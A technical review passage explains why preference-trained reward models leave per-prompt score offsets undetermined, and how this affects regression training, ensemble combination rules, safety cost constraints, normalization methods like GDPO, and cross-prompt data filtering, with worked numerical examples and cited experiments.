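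The regression model's scores typically stay between 0 and 4, where 4 stands for perfectly helpful, 3 for mostly helpful and 0 for not helpful. The best model started from that regression model and was then trained on preferences. An extrapolation step then moved its weights further in the direction that preference training had moved them, which raised its RewardBench score to 94.1. Its scores on RewardBench responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response with a score of −15 was as likely to be the better one in its pair as the worse one. The ratings had fixed the level of the regression model's scores, but the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't preserve that level, and the extrapolation step may have moved the scores further from it. Keeping the second part of the regression error, K(r̄ − s̄)², in the loss during preference training could prevent this drift.

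Wang and colleagues also use the unanchored scores to explain why the reverse order, Bradley-Terry training followed by regression, worked badly. The regression has to move scores between −35 and 5 onto a scale from 0 to 4, so its early losses are extremely large.

Preferences and ratings agreed closely but not completely, with a correlation of 0.90 between preference strength and the difference in helpfulness ratings. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. This extra detail helped with ranking. Weighted Bradley-Terry training raised the regression model's score from 93.0 to 93.7 with the actual preferences, but gave 92.9 with preferences derived from the ratings. In DPO, the actual preferences gave a length-adjusted win rate of 40.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 32.6% for pairs derived from the ratings.

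Wang and colleagues point to similar findings in survey research. Alwin and Krosnick found in 1985 that rating and ranking questions measure people's overall values about equally well but capture different aspects of them. McCarty and Shrum found in 2000 that forcing people to rank produced more differentiated answers than rating scales did.

In the preference task, annotators could make one judgment of absolute quality, that neither response was valid. The guidelines reserved this label for pairs so bad that choosing a winner was pointless, such as two wrong answers to the question of what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 p.m. in San Francisco. These labels place both responses below a standard, but the team left them out of the training data because they don't name a winner.

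Wang and colleagues recommend regression models for filtering data by a fixed cut-off and say that Bradley-Terry models can only support relative filtering. This follows from how each kind of model defines its scores, but they didn't test it with a filtering experiment. The ratings may also not be fully absolute, because annotators saw both responses before rating either. A mediocre response may have got a higher rating next to a bad one than it would have alone.

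### Absolute labels alongside comparisons

A developer can also keep the comparisons and add a few absolute labels. Suppose annotators say whether a single response is acceptable, and the model assumes that

P(y is acceptable, given x) = σ(r(x, y) − τ)

where τ is a fixed threshold. This is the Bradley-Terry model with an imaginary opponent whose score is τ on every prompt. If 88% of annotators accept a summary of the beach post, its score is about 2 above τ. Because all prompts share the opponent, each labelled response fixes the level of its own prompt relative to all the others. In the four-response example from earlier, an absolute label on A and another on C would also have linked the two unlinked pairs.

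*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) combines the two kinds of data on a bounded scale. Its reward model gives each response a probability for every rating on the scale. The predicted preference is the probability that the chosen response gets a higher rating than the rejected one when the two ratings are drawn independently. A bounded scale doesn't fix the level on its own. On a scale from 1 to 10, the model predicts the choice with certainty if it gives all the probability to 3 for the chosen response and 2 for the rejected one, and also if it gives it all to 9 and 8.

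The method therefore adds labels of good, normal or bad to some of the responses. Each label corresponds to a part of the scale, and training concentrates the response's probability in that part. The loss also works on pairs without quality labels, so a developer doesn't have to label the whole dataset.

For models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points. They lowered accuracy on RewardBench by 0.2 to 2.4 points, though the paper leaves RewardBench out of one of its averages because of known data contamination. The changes are small, as one might expect when the labels mainly add information about levels and the benchmarks mainly test rankings. The paper also reports that the distribution of its scores reflects absolute quality, which is closer to the labels' purpose.

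### Comparisons across prompts

Comparisons between responses to different prompts would also determine the difference between the prompts' levels. Suppose 95% of annotators prefer the better excellent response to the better useless one. Their scores then differ by 2.9, and since the gap within each prompt is 1, the scores are 2.9 and 1.9 on the first prompt, and 0 and −1 on the second. The model then predicts that 87% of annotators would prefer the weaker excellent response to the better useless one, which could be checked by asking them.

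If comparisons link all the prompts, only one constant for the whole model remains undetermined. Linking N prompts takes at least N − 1 comparisons. A dataset of 10,000 prompts with one pair each would therefore need at least 9,999 more comparisons, unless the network can estimate some prompts' levels from those of similar prompts.

In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Sun and colleagues recommend cross-prompt comparisons for a different reason. They expect annotators to label these pairs more accurately, assuming that a larger gap between true scores makes a correct choice more likely. Two responses that one model writes to the same prompt are often about equally good. If their true scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, in units of annotator noise, annotators pick the better one about 67% of the time. Responses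 to different prompts tend to be further apart because average quality differs between prompts. Sun and colleagues prove that annotators label cross-prompt pairs at least as accurately, provided that the true scores for each prompt follow a symmetric distribution with a single peak and that accuracy rises with the gap at a diminishing rate.

The theorem assumes that the true scores of responses to different prompts are already on one scale. It also measures the quality of labels only by whether they are correct, even if they aren't informative. If the average scores on two prompts differ by 10 and the responses to each prompt vary by about 1, nearly all the cross-prompt labels will be correct. But nearly all of them will just show which prompt has the higher average, with little information about which response to a prompt is better.

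Experiments by Sun and colleagues suggest that this didn't happen on their data. They took prompts from two public dialogue datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, generated responses with six language models, and had simulated annotators compare 40,000 pairs. Small reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs beat those trained on same-prompt pairs in best-of-n sampling. The advantage was largest when the two responses to each prompt were of similar quality. It mostly disappeared when each same-prompt pair consisted of the best and worst of ten responses, though cross-prompt pairs did no evident harm. Randomly drawn pairs, which are what developers normally have, resembled the pairs of similar quality.

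The simulated annotators were existing public reward models with added noise. Such a model can score any two responses, so it always produces a choice, even where a person might find the comparison meaningless, and its choices across prompts include its own offsets. These offsets don't affect best-of-n, which compares responses to the same prompt. The experiments support cross-prompt comparisons as a way to learn rankings, but they don't test whether the comparisons give the right levels or whether people can make them reliably.

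### Different raters and different kinds of prompt

Absolute ratings depend on who gives them. If a lenient annotator adds 1 point to every rating and rates both responses to a prompt, the gap between the ratings stays the same and their mean rises by 1. When the squared error is split into a gap term and a mean term, the leniency affects only the mean term, which fixes the offset. It would not change the annotator's preference between the two responses, because the extra point cancels.

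Averaging several raters' scores helps if developers assign raters to prompts at random. If leniency varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the average leniency of three raters has a standard deviation of about 0.35. HelpSteer2 uses the three most similar of three to five ratings, which removes outliers but not a bias the three raters share.

The same rater may also become stricter or more lenient over time. If a team collects ratings of poems in the first month and ratings of proofs in the second, this drift will look like a difference in quality between poems and proofs. Mixing the prompts in random order turns the drift into noise. Differences in expertise are harder to handle, because a team can't randomly assign proofs to people who don't know mathematics. The team could have the mathematicians and the other raters all rate some prompts that everybody understands,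 then subtract the difference in leniency. This assumes that the mathematicians are as lenient about proofs as they are about the shared prompts.

*WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on user satisfaction, which is also a judgment of single responses. If each user judges only the answers to their own questions, no one else rates the same prompt, so low satisfaction could reflect either a demanding user or poor answers. Satisfaction also depends on what the user expected, so two people may be equally satisfied with answers of very different quality.

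Even careful raters may use the scale differently for different kinds of prompt. A correct and complete proof can earn 4 out of 4 for being perfectly helpful, while a very good poem might get a 3 because a better one is always imaginable. A cut-off of 3.5 would accept ordinary proofs and reject nearly every poem. If raters instead graded each response against what is typical for its kind, the average poem and the average proof would get the same rating, which amounts to centering the scores by kind of prompt. A regression model reproduces either way of rating equally well.

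Cross-prompt comparisons have the same difficulty, because the result depends on how the question is worded. Annotators could be asked which response serves its own prompt better, or which response they would rather have. On the first question, a perfect birthday greeting would probably beat a decent but incomplete answer about whether two medicines are safe together. On the second, it would probably lose, so the two questions would give the prompts different levels. Labels for whether a multiple-choice answer is correct mean the same thing on every prompt, but no such label exists for a poem.

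## Thresholds and combinations of separately trained reward models

Developers often score responses with more than one reward model. They may train one for helpfulness and another for safety, or several copies of one model in the hope that their errors differ. Each model has its own scale and its own offset on every prompt, which affect some ways of combining the scores but not others. A threshold such as "safe if above t" raises the same problem, because the preference data don't determine t.

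### Adding, multiplying and taking the minimum

Suppose model 1 gives responses A and B to the same prompt scores of 2 and 1, and model 2 gives them 0 and 1.5. Adding 5 to both of model 2's scores leaves every preference it predicts unchanged, but it changes the choice under most combination rules:

| Rule | A and B, original scores | Choice | A and B, model 2 raised by 5 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
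| Mean | 1 and 1.25 | B | 3.5 and 3.75 | B |
| Minimum | 0 and 1 | B | 2 and 1 | A |
| Maximum | 2 and 1.5 | A | 5 and 6.5 | B |
| Product | 0 and 1.5 | B | 10 and 6.5 | A |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.5 and 1.22 | B | 2.38 and −0.03 | A |

The median of two scores is their mean, so seeing the effect on the median requires a third model. If model 3 scores A at 1 and B at 1.2, the median scores of A and B are 1 and 1.2 before the change and 2 and 1.2 after it, so the choice moves from B to A.

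The mean is safe because it is a weighted sum. With weights w_1 and w_2 and offsets c_1(x) and c_2(x),

w_1(r_1 + c_1) + w_2(r_2 + c_2) = (w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2) + (w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2)

The last bracket is the same for every response to the prompt, so it is a single prompt offset. It therefore doesn't affect best-of-n or the KL-regularized optimum for a weighted sum, just as a prompt offset doesn't for a single reward model.

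The minimum of two scores equals their mean minus half the distance between them. Developers use the minimum as a cautious rule because they take a large distance to mean that the models disagree about the response. But the distance also depends on the difference between the models' offsets. If model 2's offset for a prompt is high enough, the minimum is model 1's score for every response to that prompt, so model 2 has no influence.

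*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares the mean and the minimum with a third rule, which subtracts λ times the variance of the models' scores from their mean. The last row of the table uses λ = 0.5, which worked best in the paper's best-of-n experiments. With the offset of 5, expanding the square gives a combined score of 1.75 r_1 − 0.75 r_2, plus a constant and minus the penalty for real disagreement. Apart from its effect on that penalty, a higher score from model 2 now lowers the combined score.

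Coste and colleagues trained the reward models in each ensemble with the same pretrained model, data and settings but different random seeds. That may keep the models' scores at similar levels, though the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't require it. Eisenstein and colleagues centered each pair's scores on zero before taking medians and minimums, and still found the minimum worse than the other rules.

Offsets don't affect how a weighted sum ranks responses to a prompt, but scales do. Suppose the annotators who judged helpfulness had a noise temperature of 0.5 and those who judged safety had one of 2. The fitted scores are the true rewards divided by these temperatures, so equal weights would count a point of true helpfulness four times as heavily as a point of true safety. Developers can't determine the temperatures from preference data, so giving each model a weight of 1 doesn't ensure that the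 two goals count equally. Even with known temperatures, a developer would have to decide how much helpfulness is worth a given loss of safety.

### Switching and multiplying

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes a rule that switches between a safety model and a helpfulness model. A logistic function converts each model's raw score to a value between 0 and 1. The reward was the safety score if the team had tagged the prompt as likely to draw unsafe responses or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it was the helpfulness score.

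On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below the 0.15 cut-off were unsafe, and these made up 55% of all unsafe responses. On ordinary prompts, where unsafe responses are rarer, a larger share of the flagged responses would probably be safe. The team also trained the safety model with an extra loss term, which used labels on single responses to teach it to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. At a cut-off of 0.5, this term raised the share of unsafe responses caught from 73.0% to 90.4%, while average accuracy on pairs rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%. As one would expect, the labels mostly improved the level of the scores.

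On a tagged prompt, every response gets a safety score, so the safety model's offset cancels when responses are compared. On an untagged prompt, one response may get a safety score and another a helpfulness score. Suppose an unsafe response has a safety score of 0.10, or −2.2 as a raw score. A good, safe response might get a raw helpfulness score of 0 and win. If the helpfulness model had an offset of −3 on this prompt, the safe response would score −3 and lose.

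After switching, the team converted the scores back to raw form and whitened them, which normally means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The aim was to improve stability and balance the reward against the KL penalty. Whitening can't correct the order of the two responses, because it applies the same increasing function to both. *Llama 2* also reports that the reward scores agreed well with three annotators' ratings on a seven-point scale. This suggests that the levels carried some information, but the average score over many prompts can rise with the ratings even if the level is badly wrong on a few.

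OpenAI's newer approach multiplies two scores. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the training that OpenAI used for GPT-5. On each safety-related prompt, the reward is

r = h · s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. The safety score measures how well the response follows a written policy: 1 for full compliance, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and values in between for borderline cases. The helpfulness score is also high for a response that declines but offers useful alternatives.

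Multiplication needs a real zero on both scales. If h had an offset a and s had an offset b, the product would be

(h + a)(s + b) = hs + as + bh + ab

so each offset would add a reward for the other quality. Consider a detailed answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.3, and a general one with h = 0.5 and s = 1. Their rewards are 0.27 and 0.5. If every safety score were 1 point higher, the rewards would be 1.17 and 1, and the riskier answer would win. On the other hand, multiplying all the helpfulness scores by a positive number never changes which response wins, because it multiplies every product by the same number. A product of positive scores is thus unaffected by scale and sensitive to offsets, the reverse of a weighted sum.

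The written policy defines the zero point for safety here, so s = 0 means the same thing on every prompt to the extent that the grader applies the policy consistently. In a controlled comparison with refusal training, the new method made responses to dual-use prompts safer and kept safety similar on benign and malicious prompts. The comparison changed the whole safety-training method, so it doesn't show whether multiplying the scores works better than taking their weighted sum.

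### A cost model with a labelled zero

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a separate cost model C(x, y) that scores more harmful responses higher. Annotators first labelled each response individually, marking it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the responses to a prompt by harmlessness and, separately, by helpfulness.

For a pair in which y_w is the more harmful response, the cost model's loss is

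−log σ(C(x, y_w) − C(x, y_l)) − log σ(s_w C(x, y_w)) − log σ(s_l C(x, y_l))

where s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss and fixes the gap. The others use absolute labels to fix the level, by comparing each response with an imaginary one that lies on the boundary between safe and harmful and always costs 0.

The loss assumes that labels and comparisons are equally noisy. If 95% of annotators call one response harmful and 60% call another harmful, the labels imply a cost gap of 2.5. If only 73% pick the first as more harmful, the comparisons imply a gap of 1, and the fitted gap will fall between the two. In the first of three rounds of training, the cost model classified 95.6% of test responses correctly as safe or harmful and ranked 74.5% of pairs correctly. In later rounds, after the team added prompts that targeted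 the model's weaknesses, classification accuracy was about 85%.

Using only a safety classifier's raw output as the cost was much less effective at making the policy harmless. The output has a zero point, but the classifier isn't trained to rank two harmful responses, so it may give the policy little guidance about which is worse.

### Limits on average cost

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most 0. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, they limited the average instead:

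maximize E[r(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

where d is a constant chosen by the developer. Training maximizes r − λC and adjusts the multiplier λ as it goes, raising it while the average cost breaks the limit and lowering it once the limit holds.

If λ is fixed, this reward is a weighted sum, and offsets in the cost model don't matter. But the limit determines λ, and the average cost includes the offsets. Suppose a prompt has two responses. The first is 1 point more helpful but costs 2 points more. The reference model writes each half the time, the KL coefficient is 1 and d is 0. Adding an offset to both costs changes the result:

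| Offset | Costs of the two responses | Final λ | Policy's share of the more harmful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 and −3 | 0 | 73% |
| 0 | 1 and −1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.05 | 25% |
| 1.5 | 2.5 and 0.5 | grows without limit | approaches 0% |

In all four rows, the predicted share of people who would call the first response more harmful is 88%. With an offset of −2 the limit has no effect, and with an offset of 1.5 no policy can satisfy it.

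A limit on the average cost over many prompts needs only the average offset to be correct, whereas a cut-off for single responses is wrong on every prompt whose offset is wrong. This is because every prompt shares the same λ, the optimal policy for a given λ doesn't depend on the offsets, and the offsets raise the average cost by the average of c(x). The constant d has the same effect as an average offset. The limit of 0 also doesn't depend on the cost model's scale, because doubling all the costs halves λ and leaves the policy the same.

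Averaging costs over prompts can hide harmful responses. A cost of 3 on one prompt and a cost of −3 on another average to 0, even though 95% of annotators would call the first response harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this problem "safety compensation". A separate limit for each prompt would avoid it, but the zero point would then have to be correct for every prompt.

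Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model, and over three rounds reduced the share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful from 53.1% to 2.5%. They also trained policies with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable multiplier, λ. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final λ has the same optimal policy as the constrained problem. The advantage of the adjustable multiplier must therefore come from how it changed during training, or from reaching a good value that lay between the seven fixed weights.

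### Limits without labels

Later methods mostly keep Dai and colleagues' limit and change how strictly the policy must meet it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several. HC-RLHF requires the policy to meet the limit with high confidence, RAD constrains the distribution of costs instead of the average, and SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off during text generation. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends Dai and colleagues' approach to models that also take images, and updates λ from a moving average of the cost.

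None of these changes sets a zero point for the cost model's scores. The 2026 paper's summary of Safe RLHF mentions harmfulness preferences as the cost model's training data but leaves out the labels on single responses. A developer who followed that summary would be limiting a quantity whose average level is arbitrary, and a high-confidence guarantee wouldn't make that limit meaningful. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) likewise fits Bradley-Terry rewards to comparisons and then sets minimum performance levels for them. It assumes those levels are given, and the comparisons can't determine them.

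In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) use comparisons to learn one reward for a main group of users and another for a protected group. They maximize the main group's reward while requiring a minimum average reward for the protected group. They note that, because of the prompt offset, this minimum must refer to a calibrated version of the protected group's reward.

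Their analysis assumes that each reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the comparisons determine all the weights. The level is then determined too, but by the features. If the only features are the amount of detail and politeness, a response with neither scores 0, whether or not it leaves the protected group badly off.

They also describe a limit that needs no zero point. It requires the policy's average reward for the group to exceed the reference model's by a set amount, so the offset cancels. In the cost example, requiring the average cost to be at least half a point below the reference model's gives the more harmful response a 25% share in every row of the table. Latham and Moharrami point out that this is a different constraint. If the reference model usually harms the group, a policy can improve on it by the required amount and still do harm.

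### Limits found by experiment

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used limits for another purpose, to stop training from pushing a reward past the point where it is still useful. They used two rewards to train GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One measured how much the wording of a reply overlapped with a human reply, and the other whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. As each reward increased, independent measures of text quality rose up to a turning point, which the researchers called the proxy point, and then fell.

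"Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF" finds the proxy point of each of two reward models, the score beyond which text quality falls. It does this by training policies on one reward at a time without a KL penalty and plotting text quality against the reward. The paper then fits a surface to both rewards together, and the surface's peak differs from the two separate proxy points because the rewards are correlated. The final method trains a policy with each reward limited to its proxy point, and learns multipliers that replace hand-picked weights.

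Neither reward came from preference comparisons, so both had fixed scales. But the procedure also works when the level is unknown. If a reward model's scores were all 2 points higher, the peak of the plot and the limit would both move up by 2, and the trained policy would be the same. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to a learned reward model. It measured quality with a separate "gold" reward model, repeated the search several times and kept the most conservative limit. Each limit is valid only for one reward model and one mix of prompts, because retraining or a new prompt set can change the average offset.

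### Normalizing scores before combining them

Developers often try to avoid these problems by normalizing each model's scores first. The table shows whether changing one model's scores can change which response to a prompt wins.

| Rule | Separate offset on each prompt | Multiplying all scores by a positive number |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | No effect | Can change |
| Minimum or median | Can change | Can change |
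| Product of positive scores | Can change | No effect |
| Sum of z-scores over a data set | Can change | No effect |
| Sum of z-scores within each prompt | No effect | No effect |
| Sum of ranks within each prompt | No effect | No effect |
| Minimum after subtracting a baseline response's score | No effect | Can change |

A z-score is a score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. Computing z-scores over a whole data set gives each model's scores a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This assumes that the models' average responses are equally good by their own measures and that a typical difference in one model's scores matters as much as a typical difference in the other's. If most of the prompts in the data set invite harm, a response with a safety z-score of 0 may be harmful.

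Z-scoring over a data set also makes a weighted sum depend on offsets, which it didn't before, because offsets increase the standard deviation by which each model's scores are divided. In a data set of two prompts, offsets of 5 and −5 would raise a model's standard deviation from 0.75 to 5.06, cutting its weight in the sum to about a seventh of what it would be without the offsets.

Standardizing scores with each prompt's own mean and standard deviation, or replacing them with ranks within the prompt, removes the offset, but the result then depends on which other responses are in the group. With only A and B from the first example, model 1 scores A higher and model 2 scores B higher, so summed z-scores and summed ranks both give a tie, even though model 2's gap is larger. Adding a response C can break the tie in either direction without changing the scores of A and B. If model 1 scores C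 at 1.5 and model 2 scores it at −8, A wins by both methods. If model 1 scores it at −6 and model 2 scores it at 0.75, B wins by both.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposed a method for reinforcement learning with several rewards that converts each reward to z-scores within each prompt before adding them. The usual practice with GRPO is to add the rewards and then normalize the total. With two responses and two rewards of 0 or 1, the usual practice gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. When one response satisfies both rewards and the other satisfies neither, GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41.

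Adding rewards before normalizing them has other drawbacks. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains models to turn music into programs, notes that the reward with the highest variance can dominate the total whatever the weights. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that when one reward tends to rise as the other falls, the total barely varies, so dividing it by its small standard deviation magnifies noise.

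Normalizing each reward separately can also magnify noise, because a near-tie counts as much as a clear difference unless the small constant that implementations add to the standard deviation is large enough to matter. *BalCapRL* (2026), on image captioning, proves that two responses with the same weighted sum generally get different advantages under GDPO. It presents this as a benefit because the training signal carries more detail. But if a developer chose the weights to specify which trade-offs are equally good, GDPO no longer treats those trade-offs as equal.

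On math problems, GDPO raised accuracy on the AIME competition by up to 6.3% over GRPO and kept more responses short. Most of its rewards were based on results a program could check, so the experiments don't show how it works with preference-trained reward models, whose scores rarely tie.

Subtracting each model's score for one shared baseline response also removes the offsets, and the minimum then measures how far a response beats the baseline on its weakest quality. If both models score the baseline at 1, A's scores become 1 and −1, B's become 0 and 0.5, and B has the higher minimum whatever the offsets. If model 2 instead scored the baseline at −3, A's scores would become 1 and 3, B's would become 0 and 4.5, and A would win. An unsafe baseline makes the safety requirement easy to pass, and an error in a model's score for the baseline shifts that model's adjusted scores for all other responses.

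Normalizing rewards doesn't ensure that their weights have the intended effect. Liu and colleagues found that when one goal is much easier than another, the policy often optimizes the easier one regardless of the weights. They got better results on the more important goal by giving the easier reward only when the harder one reached a threshold t, for example by rewarding a short answer only if it was correct. Correctness has the same zero on every question, but a preference-trained score doesn't, so if it were the harder reward, the same t would be easy to reach on prompts with high offsets and impossible on others.

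## Filtering data and judging models across prompts

Developers rank training data from thousands of prompts by reward score, and they report the average score of a language model's responses as a measure of the model's quality. Both practices compare scores across prompts, so the results depend on the prompt offsets, which preference data leave undetermined. Experiments on released reward models suggest that their score levels still carry some information about quality.

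### Filtering with scores

The simplest filter keeps the highest-scoring response to each prompt. *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024), a survey, describes developers who sample several responses, choose among them with a reward model, and fine-tune the language model on the winners. This method, best-of-n sampling, compares only responses to the same prompt, so the offsets have no effect. But it keeps a response to every prompt, even when all the sampled responses are bad.

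A developer who wants to discard the worst examples in a dataset has to compare scores across prompts. One baseline in *Superfiltering* (2024) did this with Alpaca, a public set of instructions with one response each. A reward model scored the examples, and a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model then trained on a selected 5%, 10% or 15% of them. Because each instruction had only one response, the selection depended entirely on how scores compared across prompts. The paper's own method, which estimates how difficult each instruction is to follow, produced better models at all three sizes. This may be because the reward model's score levels were uninformative, or because difficult examples teach a model more than well-answered ones.

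Other pipelines use a fixed cut-off. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns pretraining documents into pairs of instructions and answers. A judge model with 3.8 billion parameters grades each pair from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (answers the query without padding or vagueness), and the pipeline keeps those that score at least 4. Because the scale is written down, a 4 is meant to mean the same thing on every prompt, unlike a Bradley-Terry score, but the judge may still apply the scale unevenly.

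*RewardBench 2* lists data filtering among the uses of reward models and cites Meta's report on Llama 3. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski cite *R.I.P.* (2025), a paper on choosing training prompts, as an example of data selection. Each prompt's offset affects which prompts are chosen if the rule is to keep those whose responses have the highest average score, but not if it is to keep those with the largest gap in score between the best and worst response.

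The average score of a filtered set can't show that the filter worked, because keeping the highest scores always raises the average. If the scores were random draws from a standard normal distribution, the top 30% would average about 1.16 and the whole set about 0, although the selected responses would be no better on average than the rest. Testing a filter requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from the reward model.

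### Measuring the selected set

The Poolwise protocol of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski takes a pool of N scored responses, a quality label u for each one from another source, and the share q to keep. It selects the K = qN responses with the highest scores, rounding K to a whole number, and reports the mean label of the selected set S:

U = (1/K) Σ u_i, summed over the responses i in S

Random selection would on average match the pool's mean label, and sorting by the labels themselves gives an upper limit. Poolwise reports within-prompt accuracy separately.

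The main test used the validation set of HelpSteer, the 2023 predecessor of HelpSteer2. It contains 378 prompts with exactly four responses each, and one annotator rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The test kept 30% of the 1,512 responses, or 454. The average rating is 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the highest-rated responses. Selections by six public reward models with seven to eight billion parameters averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, achieving about 41% to 56% of the possible gain over random selection.

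Dividing the 454 places better among the prompts, while keeping each prompt's ranking, would recover 0.36 to 0.48 points of the remaining shortfall. Correcting the rankings as well would add only another 0.035 to 0.055. With the right offsets, then, the same rankings would have selected nearly the best possible set. This is partly because ratings on a five-point scale often tie. On 57 of the prompts, all four responses had the same rating, so their order didn't matter.

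### Subtracting each prompt's level

If the levels were arbitrary, removing them should improve the selection or at least do no harm. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by generating twelve reference responses per prompt, six from each of two small language models, and scoring them with the reward model under test. They then subtracted the average reference score from the scores of the four rated responses. The ranking within each prompt stayed the same, but all six reward models selected less helpful responses:

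| Reward model | Training data | Mean rating selected by raw score | Change after centering | Share of selection replaced | Mean rating of removed responses | Mean rating of added responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | preferences | 3.27 | −0.33 | 50% | 3.31 | 2.65 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | preferences | 3.24 | −0.26 | 50% | 3.24 | 2.71 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | preferences | 3.20 | −0.15 | 38% | 3.15 | 2.76 |
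| ArmoRM | ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 | 28% | 3.30 | 2.84 |
| URM | ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 | 31% | 3.27 | 2.79 |
| DPA | ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 | 23% | 3.21 | 2.92 |

The change equals the share replaced times the difference between the added and removed ratings. For the first model, this is 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33, a loss of about three quarters of its gain over random selection. For DPA, the loss is about a seventh of its gain.

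With centering, 29 to 102 fewer of the 454 selected responses came from the third of prompts with the best-rated responses, and 28 to 91 more came from the third with the worst-rated. A centered score measures how much better a response scores than the reference responses to the same prompt, so a mediocre answer to a question that the small models got wrong can displace a good answer to a question that they answered well.

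The loss appeared whether the filter kept 10% or 70% of the pool. The researchers used half of the prompts to tune how much of the reference average to subtract, and the best amount was zero for nearly every model. Formulas that combined the raw score with the reference average did no better than the raw score alone. However, the size of the loss depended on the references, and six responses from a third small model, Phi-3.5-mini, caused a smaller loss than six from either of the original two. The reference average also reflects how good the reference models are at each prompt, so the test doesn't measure the prompt level alone.

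Centering also mostly lowered quality on two other data sets. On news summaries, where the quality label was the share of key facts covered, it lowered that share for five of the six models, though the drop was larger than sampling noise for only four. On instructions that a program can check for compliance, it reduced the pass rate of the selected responses by 6 to 11 percentage points for every model.

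HelpSteer2 shows more of the trade-off because it has two responses per prompt, so each can serve as the other's baseline. Without centering, 21% to 27% of the selected responses had a lower rating than the other response to the same prompt. Centering reduced this to between 10% and 18%, but the average rating of the selected set did not rise for any of the seven models tested, and for one it fell by 0.24. Centering therefore helps avoid the lower-rated response in a pair, but does little for a developer who wants the highest-rated responses in the pool.

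### What the levels contain

A reward model's between-prompt share is the fraction of the variance in its scores that comes from differences between prompts. It is 1 if all responses to a prompt have the same score but prompts differ, and 0 if scores for the same prompt are no more alike than scores for different prompts. On HelpSteer2, the six reward models had shares of 0.34 to 0.64. The share for human ratings of the same responses was −0.01, which is within sampling error of zero.

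The models therefore scored whole groups of responses high or low where people saw no difference between the groups. But the human figure may be too low, because HelpSteer2 annotators rated the responses to a prompt in sequence, which may have led them to spread the ratings apart. On HelpSteer, where annotators rated responses independently, the human share was 0.26 and all eighteen scorers tested had shares between 0.45 and 0.65. Noise lowers the human share because only one annotator rated each response. Correcting for this gives 0.32 to 0.55, depending on the assumed reliability of the annotators, so the scorers' shares on HelpSteer may be only slightly higher than the human share.

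The levels can be uninformative even when the share is high. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction and scored the responses again. The scores still clustered by original prompt, since responses to the same prompt resemble one another in topic, format and length. But on HelpSteer, the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating fell from 0.40–0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. The useful part of the level therefore depends on how well the responses fit their prompt, which a score based only on the response's style would miss.

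Those correlations use the same responses for both averages, which inflates them if the model simply judges each response well. To avoid this, the researchers also compared the scores of half of a prompt's responses with the ratings of the other half. On HelpSteer the correlation was 0.22 to 0.31, compared with 0.38 between the human ratings of the two halves, so the models captured much of what can be predicted about one response's quality from another's. On HelpSteer2 the correlation was close to zero, as expected if the ratings contain no prompt level to predict.

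Score levels that are useful for ranking a pool may still be unsuitable for a fixed cut-off. The cut-offs mentioned earlier kept 30% of the half of HelpSteer used to set them and 26% to 35% of the other half. On HelpSteer2, they kept 46% to 60% of responses for five of the six reward models and about 32% for the sixth, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. The selected HelpSteer2 responses had average ratings of 3.19 to 3.39, about the same as the HelpSteer responses used to set the cut-offs, so the larger yield may mean that HelpSteer2 has more good responses or that its annotators were more generous. The share of selected responses rated below 2 rose from at most 3% in HelpSteer to between 3% and 9% in HelpSteer2. A developer who needed a set of a particular size, or a guarantee about the worst responses in it, would have to reset the cut-off for each data source.

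### Training with correct, shuffled and missing averages

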